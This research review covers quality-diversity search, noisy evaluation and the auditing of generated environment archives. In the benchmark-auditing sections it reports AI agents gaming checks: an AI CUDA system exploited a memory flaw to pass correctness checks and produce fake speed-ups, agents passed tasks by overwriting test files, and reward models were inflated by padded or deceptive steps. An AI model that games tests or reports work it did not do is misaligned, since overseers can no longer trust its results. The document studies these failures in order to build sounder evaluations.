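In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) compared search algorithms on four simulated robots, running each candidate only once because computing power was limited. The best controller that MAP-Elites found for Hopper, a one-legged robot, had a recorded score of 2,648, above the 2,500 at which a robot counts as having learned to walk. When they watched this controller run, the robot hopped forward a few steps and fell.

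Tjanaka and colleagues suggest noise as one explanation, since a single good run is enough to get a controller into the archive. They ran each elite ten times and compared its average score with its recorded one. The Hopper elites from MAP-Elites scored an average of 509 points below their recorded scores. For the other three robots, the average drop was between 109 and 339 points.

The fall alone could have been one unlucky run, but the average drop is good evidence that the recorded scores were too high. It is less clear how typical this is of Hopper. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) studied the same four robots and found Hopper's controllers more reproducible overall than the other robots'. Its version of MAP-Elites altered elites differently, so the two searches may have found different kinds of hopping.

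### Testing candidates more than once

The simplest remedy is fixed resampling, which evaluates every new candidate N times and uses the average. This divides the standard deviation of the noise by √N, but the same budget covers fewer candidates. Suppose a cell has a budget of 50 evaluations, and that true fitness across candidates and the noise in a single evaluation both have a standard deviation of 1. The shrinkage formula then gives these averages for the winner.

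| Candidates | Evaluations of each | Winner's recorded fitness | Winner's true fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3.18 | 1.59 |
| 25 | 2 | 2.41 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.22 | 1.11 |

Evaluating each candidate ten times makes the recorded scores nearly accurate, but the winning candidate is clearly worse than with one or two evaluations. Most of the extra evaluations go to candidates that would not have won.

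Adaptive sampling, which Justesen, Risi and Mouret introduced in 2019, uses tests more selectively. A newcomer replaces an elite only if it still scores higher after the same number of evaluations, and the program tests the elite again after each failed challenge. If an elite's average descriptor shifts to another cell, the program moves the elite there and fills the old cell with a reserve candidate.

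This last rule is essential. In their 2020 experiments, Flageat and Cully tried a version that could not move its elites, and it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. A good solution in the wrong cell had an accurate fitness score, and even a lucky rival that belonged in the cell could not displace it. The full method avoids this, but it is slow on modern hardware because the number of tests each candidate needs depends on the results of earlier tests.

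Archive-sampling, one of the methods in the 2023 benchmark, is easier to run in parallel. In every round, it empties the archive, tests each stored solution once more, and puts them all back according to their updated averages. A new candidate needs only one test to enter, but one that scored well by luck soon loses its place. Retesting takes more evaluations as the archive grows. With 1,024 cells and two solutions in each, it takes 2,048 evaluations per round before any new candidates are tested.

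### Deep Grid

Deep Grid needs no repeated tests. Each cell holds up to, say, 50 solutions. Every new candidate enters its cell whatever its score, and replaces a random member if the cell is full. To choose a parent, the program picks a random cell and then a member of it, with higher-scoring members more likely to be picked.

A solution with a lucky score usually doesn't last long under these rules. In a full cell of 50, each member has a 36% chance of surviving the next 50 arrivals and about a 1% chance of surviving the next 230. A solution that really belongs in the cell tends to leave offspring there, so its relatives gradually take over. In the 2020 experiments, Deep Grid misplaced only about 20% of its cells.

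Deep Grid also throws away good solutions at random, and it relies on offspring behaving much like their parents. With the neural-network controllers in the 2022 study by Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, Deep Grid's QD-score loss was close to that of plain MAP-Elites, while fixed resampling reduced the loss on every robot. Deep Grid may also work poorly on mazes, because adding a single wall can make an easy maze impossible.

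### What the benchmark found

Flageat and Cully compared these methods on a robot arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". They gave every method the same number of evaluations per round, which they varied from 256 to 16,384, and repeated each run ten times. They replaced the original adaptive sampling, which was too slow, with a parallel approximation.

Deep Grid gave the best combination of corrected QD-score and speed on the arm, the six-legged robot and the walker. On the ant, which Flageat and Cully consider the hardest task, Archive-sampling and the parallel adaptive method beat every other method when the budget was large enough to run them. Fixed resampling was disappointing, and with 256 evaluations per round it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. They suggest that it rejects unsteady early controllers that could have led to good ones later. The loss of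 candidates shown in the table above probably contributes too.

*Extract-QD Framework* updates the comparison with a new method, Extract-ME, which reserves a quarter of each round's evaluations for retests, so the number of retests doesn't depend on the size of the archive. Extract-ME removes a random selection of stored solutions, favouring the best in each cell, and tests them again along with the new candidates. It then adds them all to the archive by the same rules.

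With 1,024 evaluations per round, Extract-ME did at least as well as every other method on all tasks and better than all of them on the ant. Archive-sampling could not run on two of the tasks because retesting the whole archive would have exceeded the evaluation budget. Deep Grid performed poorly when the descriptor noise was large relative to the cell size. The original adaptive sampling, included this time, did well on the arm, but on the other tasks it used so many evaluations for retests that it explored too little.

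Flageat and colleagues also added the retesting step to PGA-MAP-Elites, a search that uses gradients to improve controllers. The new version used 32 of its 128 evaluations per round for retests, and its corrected QD-score was higher on all three robots they tried. Retesting seems worthwhile even when it leaves fewer evaluations for new candidates. However, one laboratory at Imperial College London contributed to nearly all of this work, and most of the tasks involve robot control, so using a quarter of evaluations for retests is only a reasonable starting point for a search over levels.

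These results concern accurate scores, but a user may also want steady behaviour, which can conflict with high performance. For example, a robot may fall more often with a fast gait than with a slow one. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) adds versions of fixed resampling and Archive-sampling that take both performance and steadiness into account.

### ARIA

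ARIA (Archive Reproducibility Improvement Algorithm) changes the solutions themselves to make them more reliable. Grillotti and colleagues run it after another search has finished.

1. Test each elite many times and find the cell that contains its average descriptor.
2. Make thousands of slightly altered copies and test each one once.
3. Rank the copies. Those that landed in the cell come first, in order of fitness, followed by the rest in order of their distance from its centre.
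4. Shift the elite's parameters towards those of the higher-ranked copies, and repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 100 times.
5. For each cell that is still empty, start from the solution in a neighbouring cell and steer it into the empty one in the same way.

Each shift depends on thousands of evaluations, so one lucky result has little influence. But 100 shifts with 4,096 evaluations each come to about 410,000 per cell, and a complete run on 1,024 cells took up to 430 million. Grillotti and colleagues gave the competing methods the same total budget. The table shows the median corrected QD-score over ten runs.

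| Method | Arm | Ant | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 506 | 118 | 67 |
| Fixed resampling, 32 evaluations each | 534 | 307 | 169 |
| ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites archive | 722 | 766 | 81 |
| ARIA, starting from one optimised controller | 587 | 581 | 248 |

ARIA's gain on the ant is very large, but its result on the walker depends on the starting point. It did worse than fixed resampling when it started from a MAP-Elites archive, probably because that archive contained few good walkers. Flageat and colleagues left ARIA out of their 2025 comparison because it needs so much computation, so how it compares with Extract-ME is unknown. It also needs parameters that can change by small amounts, so it can't be used on walls or program code.

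In *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) build similar averaging into the search itself, using 512 altered copies to produce each new candidate. They report that the resulting archives are as reproducible as those from resampling methods and perform better.

### Exploits that work every time

Re-evaluation detects scores inflated by luck but misses exploits that score high reliably. A sealed maze still scores 1.0 after another 512 attempts, so the archive of 100 sealed mazes has a QD-score loss of zero after correction. Coin-flip levels also pass re-evaluation.

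Retesting during the search can help exploits. A solvable maze with a true failure rate of 0.9 produces 20 failures in 20 attempts about 12% of the time, and can then tie with a sealed maze. Further tests bring its score down towards 0.9, while the sealed maze stays at 1.0 and wins the cell. Methods that reward reproducible results, such as ARIA, have the same weakness, because an impossible task produces failure every time.

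Tjanaka and colleagues mention similar cases in robot searches. In earlier work, robots learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. They also note that controllers could fill the archive by standing in place and lifting their feet for different lengths of time. Such controllers would probably score about the same in every run, so they would pass a ten-run test of robustness. Re-evaluation changes only the random numbers, so a fault in the simulator, the checker or the agent affects the second test as much as the first.

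## How to test an archive: separating degenerate entries from different ones

To find the sealed mazes and faulty checkers that re-evaluation misses, an auditor has to change the agent, the checker or the level itself.

Suppose a search has filled all 200 cells of a grid with hard mazes. The designers want mazes that require planning and that a stronger agent can solve. When they re-evaluated every maze, the weak agent still failed at least 90% of its attempts in each one. The table shows six tests in the order the designers apply them. The counts are invented to illustrate the procedure and don't show how common each fault is in practice.

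| Test | Mainly catches | Mainly misses | Mazes taken out | Mazes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing and random agents | Trivial levels, lenient checkers | Exploits that take skill | 8 | 192 |
| Known solution, strong solver | Impossible levels | Faults that don't stop the solution | 68, plus 11 unresolved | 113 |
| Second evaluator | Exploitative levels | Errors that both evaluators share | 17 | 96 |
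| Removing the supposed source of difficulty | Levels that are hard for the wrong reason | Duplicates | 25 | 71 |
| Grouping by agents' results and by training | Duplicates | Flaws that look like a separate skill | 0 | 71, in 7 groups |
| Human inspection | Flaws nobody thought to test for | Rare flaws | 3 | 68, in 6 groups |

The tests that take the least compute come first. The order also matters because every agent fails in every sealed maze, so grouping mazes by agents' results before removing these impossible ones would mix them with sound mazes that are too hard for all the agents.

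### Agents that should fail

A do-nothing agent ends its attempt without acting, and a random agent picks its actions by chance. If either one passes a task, the task is trivial or its checker is too lenient.

τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for language-model agents, is a clear case. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The right response is to look up the rules and refuse, but the checker tested only whether the database had stayed the same. In the retail tasks, the same agent passed 6%.

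Other simple agents reveal different flaws. Some τ-bench checkers searched the agent's answer for a piece of text from the database. An agent that printed the entire database would pass those tasks, which made up 2% of the airline set and 3.6% of the retail set.

Agents this simple miss exploits that take skill. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files, which a random agent would almost never manage. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 command-line tasks and found that frontier models given only the task descriptions could pass 323 of them (16%) without doing the work. It is therefore useful to also run this test with a capable agent that has been told to cheat.

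The do-nothing agent never passes in the maze archive, which is expected because the search selected for failure. The test is more useful when fitness rewards success or a medium success rate.

In eight mazes, however, the random agent reaches the goal in more than half of its attempts. In each, the start and the goal share a small closed room, and the weak agent fails only because it keeps circling along the wall. A maze that random moves can solve requires no planning, so the designers remove these eight as trivial.

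### A solution that should work

Running a solution is the most direct way to show that a level is possible. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) applies this test to generated tasks for agents that use software tools. A language model receives the full list of correct actions and must complete the task in the simulator.

A path-finding program looks for the shortest route through each maze, and the auditors replay that route in the maze program. No route exists in 61 mazes, and in 7 more the shortest route exceeds the step limit, so these 68 are impossible. In another 12, the route looks valid on the grid, but the maze program does not count the replay as a success. This suggests a fault in the program, so the auditors keep these 12 for the next test.

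A task can pass this test and still be unsound. In the business tasks that Jiang and colleagues audited, every checker had accepted a reference solution, yet many required something not stated in the task. A reference solution can meet such a requirement because its author knows about it. A strong solver sees only the task, so its failure can expose the problem.

But a strong solver's failures are ambiguous. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes 555 automatically generated machine-learning research tasks, all of which had run from start to finish without error. GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times. It never produced a valid solution for 72 tasks (13.0%). It produced valid solutions for another 123 (22.2%) but never beat the baseline on them.

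Some of the 72 tasks may be broken and others merely too hard. Even 256 failures in a row show only that GPT-5's success rate on a task is probably below about 1.2%. The 123 tasks may include some whose baseline leaves no room for improvement.

Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for surprising results in trial runs. If agents keep failing at easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only at hard ones, there may be a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, agents succeeded at one type of attack so consistently that the team suspected a bug. The attack was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but agents could contact the server themselves. Success rates fell by 10% after the team fixed this.

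Solutions can also stop working. In OSWorld, a set of computer-use tasks, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed since the benchmark was created. Any environment that depends on something outside it needs this test repeatedly.

In the maze archive, the strong agent solves 101 of the 124 remaining mazes in most of its attempts. The other 23 include the 12 with the unexplained replay. In the other 11, the replay worked. The designers set these 11 aside without calling them degenerate, because a route exists and a better agent might find it.

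### A second evaluator

A fault in the simulator or the checker can affect every agent in the same way, so trying more agents may not reveal it. A second evaluator can reveal it if it is written from the rules of the task without reusing the first one's code.

The auditors run the 113 mazes in a second maze program and find that 17 are exploitative. In the 12 unexplained cases, the route now reaches the goal and the weak agent usually finds it. The original program had crashed on these mazes and logged each crash as a failed attempt. In the other five, the weak agent's failure rate drops below 20%, because the original program had counted each bump against the outer wall as several steps.

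For one archive of computer code, this test came too late. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to rewrite kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, to make them faster. Sakana announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code, and its report called the archive "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset". But the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw to avoid the correctness check.

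In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana confirmed this, said the system could find other exploits too, and apologised. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speed-up. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana had run its own benchmark twice, with "wildly different results". The company therefore already had two conflicting measurements but had not followed them up.

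A do-nothing test might also have exposed the memory flaw. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana used, lists kernels that do no work but pass because the evaluation reads their output from reused memory.

Zhu and colleagues later re-examined Sakana's kernels and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. Its tests had varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape or memory layout.

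Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran Sakana's revised search on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with loopholes, the search still made programs faster, but the average speed-up fell to 1.49 times. Some of the fake speed-ups had been between 50 and 120 times.

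A known limit can sometimes serve as a second evaluator. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) calculates the shortest time the hardware could take for each computation, and rejects any kernel that appears to be faster. This caught few of the cheating kernels, because most were not fast enough to break the limit. A language model that reviewed the code caught many more. Without these two checks and a third filter, one agent's measured average speed-up would have been 5.34 times instead of 2.85 times. Once an agent had found a shortcut, its later attempts often reused it.

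### How much a checker misses

The most detailed measurements come from websites that language models generated for training agents. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, started with 500 such sites, including shops and banks. A search program found a sequence of actions that would complete the task for 48.6% of the tasks, and for 94.8% after automatic checks and repairs. But the repair process uses the same kind of search to decide when a site is finished, so the second figure could partly reflect the search program's errors.

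To test this, they sampled 720 tasks for each way of building the sites and checked them with a separately written search program that listed the possible actions with different code and tried them in a different order. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand. They counted a task as wrongly feasible if the original program had accepted it but both the second program and the replay rejected it. The share was 12.4% for the unrepaired sites and 2.3% for the repaired ones.

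The count probably understates the errors, because a task was counted only if both programs rejected it. The same team built both programs, so the programs may share assumptions. Still, 91.7% of the tasks on repaired sites worked in the manual replay, which is close to the original program's figure.

Relying on a single measure is risky because measures can disagree. In one comparison, simple rule-based checks raised the share of tasks that the original program found feasible from 48.6% to 53.2%, but the share that people completed fell from 36.9% to 27.2%. The manual replay showed a small improvement, so it is unclear whether these checks helped.

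Zhang and colleagues also labelled 1,286 defects by hand on 80 unrepaired sites and tested five checkers against them. Precision is the share of a checker's reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that it reports.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Repairs made where nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 96.1% | 39.4% | 1.2% |
| One language model | 78.4% | 66.7% | 8.9% |
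| Majority vote over five model outputs | 83.1% | 73.6% | 6.1% |
| General-purpose team of models (AutoGen) | 86.7% | 79.5% | 4.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues' system | 91.5% | 87.2% | 2.7% |

The fixed rules rarely gave a false alarm, but they missed about 780 of the 1,286 defects. Even the best checker missed about 165, so a site that passes it may still have defects.

Checkers that grade agents' work differ just as widely. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested two on 450 hand-labelled runs in a simulated smartphone. A language model judging alone recognised successful runs with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83. Combined with its overall agreement of 0.72 with the hand labels, these figures imply that it accepted about a third of the failed runs. The second checker compared every change the agent made with a reference, using a model only for flexible content such as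 message text, and reached a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95.

Auditors can also test a checker by planting errors. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct runs from two sets of office and app tasks, changed one thing in each, and inspected the stored data to confirm the effect. The checkers accepted no run with a confirmed omission or wrong value, but they accepted runs with unrequested changes. AppWorld's checker passed six runs with a duplicate payment request or a duplicate song. WorkArena's checker, called once after the agent submitted a form, passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had a new value.

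When AppWorld's tests also counted new records, they rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the six correct runs. Abrich wrote the errors after reading the checkers' code, so these results don't show how often real agents make such mistakes. They do suggest that a second evaluator should check everything the task was supposed to leave unchanged.

### Removing the supposed source of difficulty

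A maze can be solvable and correctly scored but still hard for the wrong reason. To test for this, auditors remove the feature that is supposed to make the maze hard and run the same agent again. If the failure rate hardly changes, something else probably caused the failures.

The designers believe that dead ends make their mazes hard. To test this, a program walls off every dead end at its entrance and leaves all routes to the goal open. The weak agent's failure rate falls by more than half in 71 of the 96 remaining mazes but barely changes in the other 25. The auditors then flip those 25 mazes from left to right. The mirrored mazes require exactly as much planning as the originals, but the weak agent solves most of them because it is bad at left turns. The designers remove all 25 because they are trivial as tests of planning.

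Removing one feature can change another. For example, walling off dead ends also leaves the agent less space to wander in, which could lower its failure rate even if the dead ends required no planning. As a control, the auditors can block the same number of squares elsewhere without closing the shortest route.

For a task written in words, the equivalent test is to rewrite it in plain language. *AutoGym* (2026) calls the difficulty of tasks that a language model generates in a single pass "largely cosmetic", because models of similar ability can often solve them despite the convoluted wording.

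Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, used this kind of test to correct their own explanation. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. They used MAP-Elites to find edits that made a correct mathematics solution wrong but raised its average score. The best edits added confident steps that claimed to verify the wrong answer, so the deception seemed to explain the higher scores.

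They then replaced the deceptive text with filler and restatements of the goal. The search still found 47 edits that raised the score, all of which used this padding. Edits that made the solution wrong without adding padding never raised the score. Whether or not the added steps were deceptive, they scored above the solution's average and so raised it.

### Grouping by results and by training

The 71 remaining mazes all seem to be hard because of their dead ends, but the agent may fail in all of them in the same way. Comparing their layouts won't show whether it does, because irrelevant walls make copies look different. Even the Vendi Score depends on the similarity function the user supplies.

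A panel of agents with different weaknesses gives a better comparison. Suppose the auditors have six, including one with a short memory and one that never turns back. Each maze then has a list of six success rates, and mazes whose lists agree within sampling error form a group. With 20 attempts per agent on each maze, a success rate near one half has a standard error of 0.11, which would make the groups hard to separate. With 100 attempts the standard error is 0.05, but testing all 71 mazes then takes 42,600 runs. The mazes fall into nine groups, and the largest contains 38.

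Two groups can still require the same skill, so the auditors check for this by training agents. For each group, they train a copy of the weak agent on part of the group, then test it on the rest and on the other eight groups. Two groups probably require the same skill if training on either one helps with the other as much as training on the other directly. Since any practice may help a little, the auditors also train a control copy on random mazes for the same length of time. They merge two pairs of groups based on these tests, leaving seven groups.

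Shihab and Afrin's experiment shows how training can reveal hidden duplication. They fine-tuned the reward model on attacks from their archive and searched again for attacks on 54 other problems. The number of problems with a successful attack fell from 8 to between 2 and 4. Training on random attacks, or only on the strongest ones, reduced it to 2.

The archive's variety therefore brought no visible benefit, although differences this small could easily be due to chance. One likely reason is that all 20 attacks the search had found on the training problems used the same kind of edit, out of five kinds.

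Training an agent on a collection can also test the collection as a whole. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on their repaired websites, and it succeeded in 43.8% of tasks on WebShop, a separate shopping test, compared with 29.6% for an agent trained on unrepaired sites. Part of the gain came from a more detailed reward, since the figure was 37.2% with a simple success-or-failure reward. Such a result shows that a collection is useful, but it does not identify the bad entries.

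### Where people should look

Human attention is the most limited resource in an audit, so it should go where flaws are most likely. Selection concentrates errors among the top scorers, as Sakana's fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times illustrate. The auditors therefore watch recordings of the 20 highest-scoring mazes, at least one maze from each group, and a few chosen at random.

In one group of three mazes, a person notices two goal markers on the screen. When the search moved a goal, it sometimes left the old marker in place, although only the new one counted. The weak agent walks to the old marker and stops there.

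All the earlier tests had missed this. Both maze programs read the same level file, so they counted the same goal. The strong agent had learned to keep looking when the first marker didn't work. Each old marker lay in a dead end, so walling off the dead ends hid it, and the weak agent did better. The three mazes formed their own group because they shared a flaw that none of the others had.

This leaves 68 mazes in six groups. Coverage falls from 100% to 34%, and the archive contains six ways to defeat the weak agent instead of the apparent 200.

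The auditors should also watch a few of the rejected mazes, because any of these tests can remove a good one. If the entries were test scenarios for language models, people could check a judge model's realism ratings at the same time.

### What a clean sample permits

People can look at all 68 mazes, but they can't look at an archive of 10,000. Suppose such an archive has passed the automatic tests, and a person inspects n entries chosen at random and finds nothing wrong. If a share d of the archive is degenerate, the chance of a clean sample is about

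(1 − d)ⁿ

The largest share that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. For n = 60, this is 4.9%. A clean sample of 60 therefore leaves it possible, at 95% confidence, that up to about 5% of the archive is degenerate, or nearly 500 of the 10,000 entries. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean inspections. In an archive of only 200, a sample of 60 covers a good part of the whole, and the limit is 8 entries, or 4%.

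The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every degenerate entry. If the inspector catches only 80% of them, the limit for 60 clean inspections rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. The sample must also be random. Inspecting the top scorers is a better way to find flaws, but those inspections can't be used for this estimate, so an audit needs both kinds of sample. The result also doesn't apply to another run of the same search, in which one early exploit might spread through half the archive.

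Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how the archive will be used. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, training on a pool that had a 5% leak from the start barely reduced accuracy. Someone who uses an archive to find out where a robot is dangerous has more reason to worry about the worst entry. A limit on the share of bad entries does not show how bad any of them is.

### Coverage and the worst entry

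Shihab and Afrin prove that auditors can't use coverage alone to infer how bad the worst remaining problem is. Even if they have examined and repaired 96% of the cells, the worst remaining problem may be more than about 4% as bad as the worst one at the start.

They define the severity of a cell, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the worst that any possible entry in it could do. In their own archive, this is the largest rise in score that an edit in the cell can give to a solution it has made wrong. Suppose auditors can guarantee a severity of at most ε in a share ρ of the cells, and no other cell has a severity above U after the repairs. Then

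average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

and at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can have a severity above ε. Coverage therefore does limit the average and the number of bad cells. With ρ = 0.96, ε = 0.02 and U = 1, the average severity is at most about 0.06.

High coverage does not limit the severity of the worst cell. Suppose every cell starts with the same severity, and auditors repair all but one of them perfectly. In a large enough grid, coverage can be arbitrarily close to 100% while the last cell is as severe as it was at the start, so no formula that uses only coverage can guarantee that the worst cell has improved.

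Shihab and Afrin illustrate this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities. After MAP-Elites explores the grid, they set the severity of every cell it has reached to 0.0167.

| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

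The worst case doesn't improve between 55% and 82% coverage. At 96%, about 23 cells remain uncovered, and the worst of them has a severity of 0.62, roughly fifteen times what the tempting rule predicts.

The experiment also makes coverage look more effective than it would be in a real archive, because reaching a cell repairs everything in it. In a real archive, a cell stands for a huge number of possible entries. Finding nothing wrong with the elite does not show that the other entries are sound, and even a long search of the cell gives only a lower limit on its severity.

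A worst-case limit needs an additional assumption about how quickly severity can change between similar entries. Let r be the largest distance from any possible entry to the nearest one that the auditors have examined, and let L be the most that severity can change per unit of distance. If every examined entry has a severity of at most ε, then

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r

Shihab and Afrin applied this formula to their real archive of 25 cells, with an observed L of 0.46 and an assumed ε of 0.02. The result was 0.48 whether they counted 5 cells or 20 as examined, because some kind of edit always remained unexamined. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25. They don't treat these figures as guarantees, because the true L could be larger than the observed one and their distances are between cells rather than between actual edits.

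For the mazes, the formula gives no useful limit if we use the obvious distance, the number of squares on which two grids differ. When a goal has only one open side, a single extra wall can turn a sound maze into an impossible one. If sound mazes have severity 0 and impossible ones 1, L is therefore at least 1 per square. Any unexamined maze differs from every examined one by at least one square, so the limit is at least 1, which is already the highest possible severity.

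Auditors would need the formula for flaws that no program can check, but not for sealed mazes, because a path-finding program can check every maze in the archive. A distance based on agents' performance might change more smoothly with the severity of the flaw, but measuring it for an unexamined maze would require running the agents in it.

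## Guards built into the search, and what they cost

An audit finds degenerate entries only after the search has used computation on them. Designers can also act earlier, by changing how the search generates environments, which ones it admits, how it scores them, how strongly it selects and how reliable its checker is. Each guard has a drawback, which may be extra computation, less variety or the mistaken rejection of sound environments.

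### Levels that always have a solution

For the mazes, the generator could draw a route from start to goal first and then place walls only on the other squares. Every maze would have a solution, so the agent would waste no attempts on sealed ones. But this method makes mazes with many routes more common. If every route is equally likely to be drawn, a maze with ten routes of the same length can arise in ten ways, so it appears ten times as often as a maze with one such route and the same number of walls. A designer who wanted mazes that require planning would get more open ones instead.

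The alternative is to generate mazes freely, test each one and try again after a failure. This takes longer but leaves the relative frequencies of the solvable mazes unchanged. Sygkounas and colleagues use this method for the mazes in COvolve, and the language model must not alter the helper functions that check each layout. These functions search outwards from the start for a path to the goal, accounting for locked doors and their keys. If a layout fails, the code may try up to 1,000 more before it stops and records the failure.

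The assurance such a check gives depends on the domain. In COvolve's two-dimensional navigation game, the agent is a disc, so the program enlarges every obstacle by the disc's radius and then looks for a path. For the driving simulator, COvolve relies mostly on instructions in the prompt to leave at least one feasible way to drive the route, keep the existing safeguards and avoid buses and trucks. A language model can fail to follow these instructions, so they give less assurance than a path search.

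The guard in the navigation game can also exclude good levels. It rejects a new obstacle if the obstacle's enlarged outline touches an existing obstacle, which rules out an L-shaped wall made of two adjoining rectangles, even when the agent could easily walk around it. Sygkounas and colleagues ran no comparison without the feasibility checks, so it is unclear how many impossible levels the checks kept out.

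### Admitting only what is neither too easy nor too hard

In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley published POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker together with the controllers that attempt them. To meet POET's minimal criterion, a new course must give the controller a score between a lower and an upper limit. POET then ranks the courses that pass by novelty, so making a course as hard as the criterion allows does not in itself raise its rank. This weakens the pressure towards impossible courses but adds pressure to score well on the novelty measure, which can be exploited in other ways.

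For the mazes, a similar rule might admit a level only if the agent succeeds in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts. This rule always rejects a sealed maze, but it also rejects a sound maze 74% of the time if the agent's success rate on it is 5%, and 39% of the time if the rate is 10%. Q-DEG's rule that cancels the score after four failures has the same weakness. The 2-to-18 rule also admits the coin-flip maze almost every time.

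POET's limits are relative to the current controllers, so a course that is too hard now may qualify once the controllers improve. A search that stores rejected courses can test them again later.

Another kind of admission test checks whether a known solution works. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites command-line tasks for training language-model agents, changing the instruction, files, reference solution and tests together. The system admits a task only if the reference solution passes the tests. The paper compares four ways of choosing the rewrites. To produce 100 accepted tasks, each method built 194 to 210 task directories and used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens, or about two directories and 23,000 to 29,000 tokens per accepted task.

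All four methods used the same test, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test improved training. Better evidence comes from the self-play experiment in which accuracy on Python tasks collapsed in every run without a gate.

Wu and colleagues also offer an alternative to discarding tasks that are too hard. For each existing task, the program measures the agent's success rate and considers making the task harder, making it easier or varying it at the same difficulty. It predicts the success rate p after each change and prefers the change with the highest value of

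exp( −(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²) )

If the agent never solves a task, a variation of the same difficulty scores 0.04, while a simplified version, with a predicted success rate of 25%, scores 0.46, so the program simplifies the task. Wu and colleagues assume this shift of 25 percentage points and do not expect every task to move by that amount. Agents trained on the resulting tasks passed 49.2% of one set of command-line tests, compared with 46.8% for the best of the other three methods. Like other rewards for medium difficulty, though, the target of 50% does not steer the search away from ambiguous tasks.

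### More cautious scores

A search with several evaluators can rank each candidate by its lowest score. In the model used earlier, where the target and the error have equal variances, suppose an exploit scores 10 on one of three evaluators and scores like an average candidate on the other two. Its mean score is about 3.3, higher than the mean for 99.8% of ordinary candidates. Its lowest score depends only on the two evaluators it does not exploit.

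Using the lowest of the three scores ranks ordinary candidates less accurately than using the mean. If the three errors are independent and normal, the lowest score has a correlation of 0.80 with the target, compared with 0.87 for the mean. It is still more accurate than a single evaluator's score, which has a correlation of 0.71.

Thomas Coste and colleagues tested the idea on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). When a program picked the best of many answers, ranking each answer by the lowest score it received from several reward models almost eliminated the decline in quality that occurred with a single reward model. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward model errors but don't end it, because the models often share errors.

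In a search for hard levels, designers also have to be careful about what the lowest score means. Taking the lowest failure rate across several agents would make matters worse, since every agent fails in a sealed maze. A more useful fitness is

min( failure rate of the weak agent, success rate of a strong agent )

A sealed maze scores zero, and so does a maze that the weak agent has mastered. The drawback is that a solvable maze also scores zero if it is too hard for the strong agent.

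Designers often replace a slow simulator with a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts its results. Selecting on the predictions would favour levels where the network is wrong. In DSAGE (Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments), Bhatt and colleagues therefore use the surrogate only to propose levels:

1. The surrogate predicts how often the agent will visit each square, and from that predicts the fitness and descriptor.
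2. A quality-diversity search runs on these predictions alone and fills a temporary archive.
3. The program divides this archive into regions, picks a random level from each and runs the real agent on it.
4. Levels enter the final archive only with their measured fitness and descriptor. The surrogate then trains on the new measurements, and the cycle repeats.

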